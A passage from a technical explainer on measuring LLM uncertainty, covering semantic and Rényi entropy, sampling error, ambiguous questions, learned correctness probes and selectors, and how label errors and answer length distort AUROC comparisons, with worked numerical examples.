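This gives the correct 0.90, provided the program adds each distinct string's probability only once, however often it drew that string. Some implementations use length-normalised probabilities in this step. If "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are one token each and the end token is left out, the result then drops to 0.68, because normalisation raises the probabilities of the two longer strings for Canberra and does not change the others.

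Discrete semantic entropy replaces the probabilities with counts. If six of ten samples say Canberra in some wording, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is again 0.90. The method needs only text, so it also works with GPT-6 Astra and other models whose APIs return no token probabilities. But its scale is coarse. With ten samples, the lowest possible score is 0, when all ten agree, and the next is 0.33, when nine agree.

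### Similarity instead of groups

Grouping treats meanings as either identical or unrelated. Nikitin and colleagues point out that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Their kernel language entropy uses a table of pairwise similarities, scaled so that the diagonal sums to 1, and computes

−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues. Two equally common answers with no similarity score 0.69, the same as in ordinary entropy, and two identical ones score 0. With a similarity of 0.5 the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.56. Semantic entropy is a special case of this method.

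Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, compute a score directly from the similarities between answers, without groups or eigenvalues. For each answer, they add up an exponential function of its similarity to every sampled answer and take the logarithm. They then average the logarithms over the answers and reverse the sign. They argue that calculating eigenvalues is impractical on a large scale because the computation grows with the cube of the number of samples. For ten samples, however, that is about a thousand elementary operations, which Nikitin and colleagues reasonably call negligible compared with running the language model.

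*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) describes all these methods as either hard clustering, where each answer belongs to one group, or soft clustering, where an answer can belong partly to several. In practice, the soft methods also need a similarity function and at least one scale setting, and a poor choice of either can make them treat answers as similar when they differ only in the name or number that matters.

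### The Rényi family

Entropy and sequence probability belong to one mathematical family, named after Alfréd Rényi. Its members differ in a parameter α, called the order:

H_α = ln [Σ p(y | x)^α] / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy, the ordinary entropy used so far. As α grows without limit, the largest probability dominates the sum and the result approaches −ln p(y* | x), the NLL of the most likely sequence. The previous section derived these two measures from different scoring rules. In the running example, the family gives the following values in nats:

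| Order α | Four wordings | Three meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (log of the number of answers) | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 1/2 | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| 1 (Shannon entropy) | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
| ∞ (NLL of the most likely answer) | 1.05 | 0.51 |

Low orders give more weight to improbable answers, which can change how two questions rank. Suppose one question has an answer at 0.50 and fifty others at 0.01 each, while another has answers at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The NLL of the top answer is lower for the first question, at 0.69 against 0.80, but Shannon entropy is lower for the second, at 0.95 against 2.65. The NLL gives the better ranking if the fifty rare answers are harmless noise, but entropy does if they show that the model is guessing.

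For any order α above 1, H_α is at least the NLL of the most likely answer and at most α/(α − 1) times that NLL. H_α is therefore at most twice the NLL at order 2 and at most a third larger at order 4. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for each token and use it to explain why high-order scores behave much like log-probability.

There is also a way to move from the NLL to Shannon entropy one answer at a time. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, show that the K most probable answers, with probabilities p₁ ≥ … ≥ p_K, set a lower bound on predictive entropy:

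H ≥ −ln p_K − Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p_K)

With K = 1, the bound is the NLL of the most likely answer. In the running example, it rises from 1.05 to 1.15, 1.21 and 1.31 as K goes from 1 to 4. To turn the bound into a score, they sample ten answers and drop those below a probability threshold. The score needs no extra model, but they do tune the threshold on about 100 validation questions for each model and dataset.

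### Why NLL and token entropy converge in long outputs

When a model samples a token, the expected value of −ln p for that token is the entropy of the step. Individual tokens deviate from this value, but the deviations average out over a long text. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the mean NLL of a long generated text approaches the average token entropy along the same text. If every step offered two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy would be 0.33 nats per token. The mean NLL would typically differ from the entropy by about 0.21 nats after ten tokens and by about 0.02 after a thousand.

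The theorem requires the model to have sampled the text from the same probabilities that the score uses, after any temperature scaling or filtering. Every token the model can choose must also have a probability above some fixed floor, which could be as low as one in ten billion. The proof does not require successive tokens to be independent or the text to keep the same statistics throughout.

Mudireddy and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B and found that the mean NLL of each model's own text stayed within two standard deviations of the average token entropy. But on text it had not generated, Llama's mean NLL was several standard deviations above its token entropy for a magazine article and text by another model, and several below it for passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which it had apparently memorised.

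Greedy answers also fail the sampling condition. In the two-token example, greedy decoding always takes the 0.9 token, so its mean NLL stays at 0.11 at any length instead of approaching the entropy of 0.33. G-NLL and token entropy may still rank long answers similarly, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

For long sampled outputs, mean token entropy adds little to mean NLL. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between the two shrank quickly in outputs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with much of the reduction in the first ten tokens. The NLL also takes less computation. The equivalence does not extend to semantic entropy, which can be low even when token entropy is high. This would happen if a model's outputs varied freely among synonyms for a thousand tokens but reached the same conclusion every time.

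Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* that long outputs of equal length to the same prompt tend to have similar NLLs, even when they follow different paths. This requires token entropy along one path to be close to its average over all paths. They base this approximation on Yang and colleagues' measurements, not on the theorem. To the extent that the approximation holds, the NLL can't be used to distinguish a good long output from a bad one for the same prompt.

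### Estimating entropy from a few samples

In the running example, the true predictive entropy is 1.31, and an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.11. The discrete semantic entropy is also biased. Its average over all possible sets of ten samples is 0.78, below the true value of 0.90, partly because 35% of the sets contain no "Melbourne".

The error can be much larger when a model spreads a little probability over many rare answers. Suppose it gives 0.90 to one answer and 0.0001 to each of a thousand others. The predictive entropy is 1.02, nearly all of it from the rare answers. In 35% of runs, none of the ten samples is a rare answer, and the estimate is 0.11. In another 26%, two or more are rare answers, and the estimate is at least 1.93. The estimate is right on average, but an application makes only one run per question.

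Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) argue in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* that entropy estimates should account for the probability of answers that never appeared in the sample. When token probabilities are available, this unobserved probability is 1 minus the total probability of the distinct strings drawn. In the running example, a sample without "Melbourne" leaves 0.10 unobserved. For long answers, the unobserved share can approach 1. Ten different answers, each with a probability of 1 in 800, together account for just over 1% of the distribution, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 assumes that the other 99% looks like them.

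The score also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the true semantic entropy of the Canberra question falls from 0.90 to 0.76. Higher temperatures produce more alternative answers but also more nonsense. Herbold and Lemmerich consider the effect of sampling on uncertainty estimates poorly understood.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman tested how the number of samples affected their similarity-based score's ability to predict errors, using Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. At temperature 1, AUROC was 0.78 with five samples and 0.79 with ten or twenty, so a noisy estimate can still give a nearly stable ranking. At temperature 2, AUROC rose from 0.68 with five samples to 0.76 with twenty. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than twenty samples were often enough.

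Even ten samples multiply the compute needed for each answer, unless a trained probe predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal activations. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues avoid the extra compute for reasoning systems that already keep many partial answers in parallel and reweight them to favour probable ones. They use the weights to estimate the Rényi entropy of whole answers. The estimate tends to be too high. For Rényi entropy of order 4, it falls more than one nat below the true value in at most 5% of runs, however few partial answers the system keeps.

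### Grouping errors

Two-way entailment is strict, so it can separate answers that agree but differ in detail. "Canberra, which became the capital in 1927" entails "Canberra", but "Canberra" does not entail the date, so the two answers go into separate groups. If this happened to the two Canberra answers in the running example, semantic entropy would return to 1.31. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", which are compatible but not equivalent. Merging answers whenever either entails the other would be unsafe, because a vague answer such as "a city in Australia" would then put Canberra and Sydney in the same group.

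In Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman's SQuAD test, the number of groups rose with the average length of the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of this increase may be real disagreement, since longer answers make more claims that can differ. But whenever all ten samples fall into separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, so it cannot distinguish between those questions. The answers in this test were still short, mostly under fifteen words. A single group label makes little sense for a paragraph, because two paragraphs can agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth.

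Entailment errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If the classifier groups a right answer with a wrong one, entropy falls and the score overstates how much the answers agree.

### Confidently wrong answers

In 60% of runs, the model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 produces "Sydney" in all ten samples, so the discrete semantic entropy is exactly 0 even though the answer is wrong. Better grouping or more samples would not fix this. If Canberra had the remaining 0.05, the score would approach about 0.20 with unlimited samples, still far below the 0.90 of the earlier example in which the model favoured the right city.

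*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) objects to the whole approach because most such scores measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct. This is a real limit, since entropy misses errors that the model repeats across samples. Entropy can still detect other errors, because a model that lacks a fact often guesses differently from sample to sample. The share of each kind of error depends on the model and the questions, and the repeated errors matter most when an application accepts only the model's most confident answers.

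### Questions with several valid answers

Entropy can also be high when all of a model's answers are correct. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and divides its probability equally among eight correct animals, its semantic entropy is ln 8, or 2.08, more than twice that of the Canberra question. Each answer also has an NLL of 2.08, so sequence probability has the same problem.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains theoretically why scores that do well on unambiguous questions get worse on ambiguous ones. If a question has one right answer, an ideal model has an entropy of 0, so any entropy reflects some shortfall in the model. If two answers are equally valid, the ideal model has an entropy of 0.69. A model split evenly between a right answer and a wrong one has the same entropy, so entropy alone can't distinguish the two cases.

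In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested this with matched questions. They began with questions that have lists of correct answers and used GPT-5 to rewrite each in three ways. One version had a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepted any answer on the list. The third left out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking what it meant. After human checking, 539 questions of each type remained. Four open-weight models and GPT-4.1 answered them, and GPT-5 judged the results.

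The measure was the prediction–rejection ratio, which tracks how average quality improves as a system discards its least confident answers. Random discarding gets 0 and perfect discarding gets 1. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
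| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

All four scores lost about the same amount, so questions with several valid answers give no reason to prefer either sequence probability or entropy. Having several valid answers made correct responses look uncertain. Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. The models usually settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so the scores indicated less uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers.

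The last column depends on a strict marking rule. The judge marked a response to an ambiguous question correct only if the model asked for clarification, which the models almost never did. Many of those confident answers would not be errors in an application where a sensible guess at the user's meaning is acceptable. The test also left out reasoning models.

One possible remedy is to add up the probabilities of all valid answers. Goloburda and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this total stays stable as the number of valid answers grows, even though the probability of the top answer falls. But a program can compute this total only if it already knows which answers are valid, in which case it doesn't need an uncertainty score. They propose replacing the single number with separate estimates for missing knowledge, multiple valid answers and unclear questions, because each has a different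 best response. The best response to missing knowledge is to abstain or look the answer up, while a question with multiple valid answers can be answered with any of them, and an unclear question is best handled by asking the user what they meant.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that combining semantic uncertainty scores with a signal of how ambiguous the question is improved error prediction. The models that supply this signal were trained on English questions labelled for ambiguity, and many domains have no such labels.

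## Training a selector on labelled answers

Sequence probability and entropy apply the same formula to every answer. In *Do Not Design, Learn*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B gave higher probabilities to dates than to people's names when answering trivia questions, although it was about equally accurate on both. A ranking by probability can therefore put a wrong date above a correct name. A learned selector can correct for such patterns because it is trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

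### The procedure

Training a selector, like testing a score, starts with collecting labelled answers. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) used a second language model to judge short factual answers, and compared multiple-choice and yes/no answers directly with the reference answers. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the selector learns them.

The next step is to describe each answer by a list of numbers, h, such as its token probabilities or the model's internal activations. The simplest common selector is logistic regression, which computes

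P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The loss is −ln P(right) for a right answer and −ln(1 − P(right)) for a wrong one. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average loss over all the labelled answers. A neural network replaces w · h + b with a more flexible function but is usually trained to minimise the same loss.

Some settings, such as which layer of the language model to read, need a separate validation set. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers to compare. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the lead of the best-scoring layer is probably partly due to chance. The final test has to use answers that were not used for training or for choosing settings.

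The labelled answers must also include enough errors. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) warns that a selector can't learn to recognise uncertainty from questions the model has memorised or that are too easy for it. If a model is right 95% of the time, 1,000 labelled answers contain only 50 errors.

### Learning from token probabilities alone

Gupta and colleagues (2024) developed a deferral rule for cascades that learns from token probabilities, which are also used to compute sequence probability. They found that summing log-probabilities sent long outputs to the larger model too readily, while averaging them sent too many short ones. Some preference for sending long outputs was justified, because the small model's longest outputs in French-to-English translation were often repetitive.

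Averaging can also hide a single low-probability token, but quantiles reveal it. The quantile at α is the value below which a share α of the token probabilities fall, so α = 0 gives the minimum and α = 0.5 the median. In the earlier example of two ten-token answers with almost equal means, one answer has a minimum of 0.30 and a median of 0.99, while the other has a minimum and median of 0.88.

No single quantile worked best on every dataset, so Gupta and colleagues gave 20 quantiles, plus the sum and the mean, to a five-layer neural network with 32 units per layer. They trained a separate network for each dataset, on up to about 10,000 examples. The label was 1 if the larger model was right and the smaller one was wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues later distinguished these repairable errors from other errors. For translation, Gupta's network instead predicted the difference in quality between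 the two models' outputs.

The models were FLAN-T5 Base and Large, which are small by current standards. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether Large would do better than Base. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Deferral rule | MNLI | TriviaQA | German–French translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
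| Best single quantile, chosen on validation data | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Network on all 22 inputs | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus the small model's activations | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus early activations from the large model | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

On TriviaQA, the sum does much worse than chance, probably because the least probable answers are to questions that both models get wrong. Reversing the ranking, so that the most probable answers go to the larger model first, would give an AUROC of 0.69, about the same as the network's 0.68.

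Gupta and colleagues call the learned rule the most consistent performer. They also measured the quality of the whole cascade at every deferral rate on 17 datasets. By that measure, the learned rule beat the plain sum on nine, tied on two and lost on six. The six include all four datasets with fewer than 5,000 training examples. The rule may have needed more data, but three of those four datasets also had fewer than 800 test questions, so their results are noisy.

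In a follow-up with several of the same authors, *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024) returned to a simpler deferral rule, the mean log-probability, and changed the small model instead. Their training ignored tokens that neither model predicted correctly, so that the small model would not use capacity on text it would hand over anyway. On SuperGLUE, a collection of classification tasks, accuracy was 2% higher than with ordinary training when about 20% of questions went to the large model. They also adapted Gupta and colleagues' rule to a cascade that handled many tasks at once, but report that it did not match their other baselines.

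### Adding the text

Token probabilities don't indicate what the tokens mean. If a model writes that the tallest building "might be" the Burj Khalifa, a high probability for "might" is no reason to trust the answer. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore trained a selector on the question, the answer and the token probabilities. They started from RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, and placed a code for each token's probability directly after the token. To make the code, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into bands and gave each band its own block of positions in the input vector.

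They compared versions of the selector on Llama 2 7B's answers to TriviaQA:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability, no training | 0.697 |
| Network trained on token probabilities only | 0.721 |
| RoBERTa trained on text only | 0.750 |
| RoBERTa trained on text and probabilities | 0.851 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples, no training | 0.795 |

Training on the probabilities alone added only 0.024 to the untrained score. The input format may have limited that version, which took the list of token probabilities directly. Gupta and colleagues found that such lists worked worse than quantiles, since the third token of one answer does not correspond to the third token of another. Even so, most of the improvement came from combining probabilities with text.

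### Reading the model's activations

At each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, with 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. A correctness probe is a selector trained on hidden states to predict whether the answer is right. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* cites Kadavath et al. (2022) for the finding that a simple classifier, generally a single linear layer, often works well. Probes add almost no computation, but they require access to the hidden states, which commercial APIs generally don't provide.

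When training and test questions come from the same dataset, probes can be very accurate. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.868 for logistic regression on hidden states. But results depend heavily on how researchers build the probe. The hidden-state probe that Yaldiz and colleagues used as a baseline reached only 0.736 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, slightly below the 0.748 for length-normalised probability.

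Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to find out which design choices matter. On familiar data, probes on a middle layer had a prediction–rejection ratio of 0.58, and probes on the last layer had 0.52 (0 is random, 1 is perfect). When trained on a different task, they scored 0.25 and −0.05. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer also worked better on new tasks than using only the last token, although the two were almost equal on familiar data. A developer who tests only on familiar data would barely notice either difference.

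In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. For each question, they saved a hidden state from the greedy answer, sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed discrete semantic entropy. They then chose the cutoff that best split the entropies into a low and a high group, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Training requires no reference answers, and the probe can then estimate uncertainty without extra samples. It can also use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

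One experiment tested whether the probe responded to uncertainty by giving Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on examples with such passages.

On familiar data, semantic entropy probes and correctness probes detected errors about equally well. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. The probes still did worse than sampling ten answers. Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss wrong answers that the model repeats every time, as semantic entropy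 does.

### Combining probabilities and activations

Gupta and colleagues' table shows that adding activations to token probabilities gave a clear gain on MNLI but a negligible one on translation. They suggest that the large model's activations for the first output token contain most of the answer when it is a single word, but much less of it when it is a long sentence.

Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, combined many more signals to find unsupported statements in summaries of hospital records. They ran models of 7 to 8 billion parameters over each summary with and without the patient's record, and collected up to 454 features per token, including token probabilities, hidden states, attention and medical vocabulary. Medical experts had labelled the unsupported passages in 200 summaries. On the summaries written by doctors, the best selector for one 7-billion-parameter model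 had an AUROC of 0.891, against 0.720 for the strongest of eight adapted baselines. None of the baselines appears to have been fitted to the experts' labels, so the gap reflects the use of labels as well as the combined signals.

### How many labels a selector needs

About a thousand labelled questions can be enough to train a selector if later questions resemble them. Yaldiz and colleagues' selector beat the best untrained baseline on TriviaQA with that many questions, but they drew up to six answers per question, so they had more labelled answers than questions. *From Signals to Transfer* used about 1,000 answers per dataset and kept a fifth of them for testing. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* reports stable performance with 20% of its training data.

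More labels of the same kind do not prevent a selector from losing accuracy on other datasets. Stacey and colleagues trained each of their probes on 1,800 examples, and found a similar loss when they used two or four times as many.

### New datasets, subjects and models

Stacey and colleagues tested probes on three datasets of short answers and three of long ones, and moved the training data progressively further from the test data. The table gives the prediction–rejection ratio for the middle-layer probe on Llama 3.1 8B:

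| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Mixture of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training: sequence probability | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe outperformed sequence probability only when it was trained on the same dataset. For Gemma 2 9B it did worse even then, scoring 0.58 against 0.64 for sequence probability. On long answers, sequence probability was useless, and the probe helped only on data like its training data.

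The size of the drop in score depends on the correctness function. When a language model judged the short answers, the Llama probe scored 0.68 on familiar data and 0.48 after training on several datasets from a different task. With the automatic measure of factual consistency used in the table, its score fell from 0.63 to 0.35.

A probe trained on each new dataset works on that dataset, so the hidden states remain informative, but their relation to correctness changes. Stacey and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid that relies on the probe for answers similar to the training data and shifts towards sequence probability as answers become less similar. On short answers for Llama, the hybrid scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 elsewhere. It did not help with long answers, for which sequence probability is uninformative.

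Yaldiz and colleagues' selector, which takes text and probabilities as input, also transferred better to similar questions than to a different task. They trained it on two trivia datasets and tested it on five models. On a third set of factual questions, its average AUROC was 0.70, against 0.63 for length-normalised probability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it averaged 0.63, against 0.60 for length-normalised probability and 0.74 for a selector trained on GSM8K itself. An untrained formula that gives more weight to relevant tokens did as well on GSM8K, also averaging 0.63.

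Changing the language model reduced the selector's performance less. When Yaldiz and colleagues trained the selector on one model's trivia answers and tested it on another's, AUROC fell by at most 0.04. A hidden-state probe is harder to transfer because its weights are fitted to one model's internal representation. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) warns that a new probe may be needed even after further training of the same model.

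Some probes transfer well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe on GSM8K and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, then did the reverse. The probe beat every baseline in both directions, though both datasets are mathematical.

Results can also differ between language models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested how well correctness probes transfer among three datasets, and compared their accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label. The Llama probe beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on its own dataset and by 15.2 on the others. The Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than the baseline on average when tested on new datasets. These figures measure accuracy at a fixed cutoff, so a shift in the scores can lower them even if the probe still ranks answers well.

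### Learning difficulty or topic instead of truth

A selector learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. If a model does well on geography and badly on chemistry, the selector can get an AUROC well above 0.5 just by recognising the subject. Kossen and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their probe for Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. The probe predicted semantic entropy very well, even from early layers, probably because it recognised yes/no questions, which have few possible answers and therefore low entropy.

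*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Because the program has not been written at that point, the probe can estimate only how likely the model is to succeed on the task, and it gives every program sampled from the same prompt the same score.

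Comparing a selector's scores for right and wrong answers to the same question shows whether it has learned anything beyond difficulty and topic. If it hasn't, its AUROC on this comparison will be 0.5. Another control is to train a second selector on the suspected shortcut alone. In the code study, a selector trained only on prompt length scored 0.657, so prompt length could not explain the whole result. Yaldiz and colleagues' text-only version is a similar check. It had no access to Llama's probabilities or activations, yet its AUROC of 0.750 was higher than that of length-normalised probability.

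Researchers can also subtract the shortcut's influence. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used regression to remove the effects of length, difficulty and problem source from a probe's scores, then measured the AUROC of the residual scores.

Answer length may have helped Gupta and colleagues' network on MNLI. Its inputs included the sum and the mean of the log-probabilities, and dividing the sum by the mean gives the number of tokens. MNLI's answers are short labels of different lengths, so the token count partly reveals which label the small model had chosen, and the network could have learned that some labels were less reliable. That pattern would be real, but of little use for estimating uncertainty on other tasks.

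A selector that relies on the shortcut of recognising hard topics can help an application with a stable mix of questions. It may fail when the mix changes or when every question is on one topic.

### A fair comparison with sequence probability

Most published comparisons are uneven, because the selector is trained on hundreds or thousands of labels and sequence probability uses none. A selector's higher score could come from better inputs or from the labels. An operator who has labels could also use them to improve sequence probability.

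A fair test gives both methods the same labelled answers and evaluates them on the same new ones. For sequence probability, the simplest use of the labels is recalibration with logistic regression on a single input:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · ln p(y | x) + b)))

This has two parameters, a and b, so a few hundred labels are usually enough to fit it. It puts sequence probability on the same scale as the selector, so their calibration errors and Brier scores can be compared. It also allows the thresholds for both methods to be set from the same data.

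Recalibration doesn't change the ranking when a is positive, so a fair test of ranking must also use the labels to choose a variant of the unsupervised score, such as the sum, mean or minimum, and to reverse its direction if necessary. Gupta and colleagues did part of this test by using validation data to choose a quantile. On MNLI, the chosen quantile closed 0.20 of the 0.33 gap in AUROC between the mean log-probability and the network. It closed the whole gap on translation and none of it on TriviaQA, where reversing the sum would have closed the gap.

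Adding answer length and question type to the regression would strengthen the baseline further. If a probe on hidden states outperforms that baseline on new data, its advantage is more likely to come from the activations than from training on labels or a simple shortcut.

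## Controlling for labels, answer length and question mix

A comparison of two scores can be unfair even when both are tested on the same labelled answers. The labels can contain errors that favour one of the scores. Answer length and question mix can also give a high AUROC to a score that is a weak indicator of whether a particular answer is right.

### The choice of correctness function

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a program, called a correctness function, to compare each answer with a reference answer. Santilli and colleagues computed eight uncertainty scores for answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters on four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). They then labelled the same answers with seven different correctness functions. Changing the function changed both the AUROC of the uncertainty scores and their ranking.

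Some correctness functions count shared words. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this series divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the answer. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", recall is 1, precision is 1/6 and F1 is 0.29. The single word "Canberra" would have an F1 of 1. Under a cutoff of 0.5, which several published studies use, the full sentence counts as wrong.

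Like earlier work, Santilli and colleagues prompted for complete sentences, so scoring against a short reference would often penalise answers for their extra words. Recall alone doesn't penalise extra words, but it also accepts a list of guesses that includes the right one, such as "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra".

Other functions, such as BERTScore and SentenceBERT, convert the answer and the reference to vectors and measure their similarity. They also need a cutoff, and a bad one can give nearly every answer the same label. The best cutoff depends on the dataset and on how wordy the answers are. The remaining functions use a language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the reference. AlignScore uses a small model trained for this purpose, while the prompted judge in this study was Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model.

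Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers to find out which functions to trust. The two functions based on language models agreed best with the human labels. ROUGE-L recall with a cutoff of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in order, came next. The ranking of uncertainty scores was more stable across these three functions than across the others.

The human check covered 450 answers from only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and three of the four datasets. People were also told to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer only with the reference, so a wrong reference would produce a wrong human label. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judging model against human labels again before using it on a new task.

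### Random errors and errors with a shared cause

The damage that label errors do depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares pairs made up of one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. Suppose that the errors are unrelated to the score, both among the truly right answers and among the truly wrong ones. There are then three kinds of pair:

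- Both labels are correct, with probability ab. The chance that the answer labelled right scores higher is the true AUROC.
- One label is wrong. The pair really contains two right answers or two wrong ones, so the chance is 0.5.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The chance is 1 minus the true AUROC.

Santilli and colleagues add up these cases, and their result simplifies to

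measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, but they keep the AUROCs in the right order as long as a + b is more than 1. The gap in this example shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so a test needs more answers to detect it.

The ranking of uncertainty scores is no longer reliable when the same property of an answer affects both the label and the score. If a correctness function tends to mark high-confidence answers as correct, whether or not they are right, the measured AUROC is too high, and if it tends to mark them as wrong, the measured AUROC is too low. Santilli and colleagues demonstrated this shared influence with answer length. Longer answers have both a lower sequence probability and a lower ROUGE-L F1.

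Consider 100 short answers and 100 long ones, with 60% of each truly right. The correctness function labels every short answer correctly but marks half of the right long answers wrong:

| Answers | Truly right | Truly wrong | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 long | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

A score that gives every short answer 1 and every long answer 0 has a true AUROC of 0.50, because short and long answers are equally often right. The faulty labels produce 90 × 110 = 9,900 pairs of one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. In 60 × 70 = 4,200 of them, the answer labelled right is short and the other is long, so the answer labelled right scores higher. Another 60 × 40 + 30 × 70 = 4,500 pairs are ties, which count as half. The measured AUROC is (4,200 + 2,250)/9,900, or 0.65.

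A useful score can now have a lower measured AUROC than the score that reflects only length. Suppose a second score has a true AUROC of 0.70 and no relation to length. Every answer labelled right is right, so a is 1, while b is 80/110. By the formula, the second score's measured AUROC is 0.645, just below the length score's 0.652. The correctness function still labels 85% of the answers correctly. If the same 30 errors were spread evenly over short and long answers, the length score's AUROC would return to 0.50.

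Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they used the number of tokens and the number of characters in an answer as uncertainty scores. These length-only baselines were competitive with actual uncertainty scores when the labels came from word overlap or vector similarity, but they ranked last when the labels came from a language model. The researchers suggest that the same effect may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in an earlier benchmark.

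Length is probably not the only factor that affects both the uncertainty score and the correctness label. Rare words can lower an answer's probability and reduce its overlap with the reference. If a model states its confidence in words, its writing style may influence both the stated confidence and the judge's label. A learned selector also learns the mistakes in its training labels. If the same correctness function labels the test answers, reproducing those mistakes raises the selector's AUROC.

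The same risk arises when one language model both judges the answers and helps compute the score, for example by rating its own answers. An error in the model's knowledge could then produce both a high confidence score for a wrong answer and a label marking that answer correct. Santilli and colleagues point out that judging errors are fairly rare, which limits the effect.

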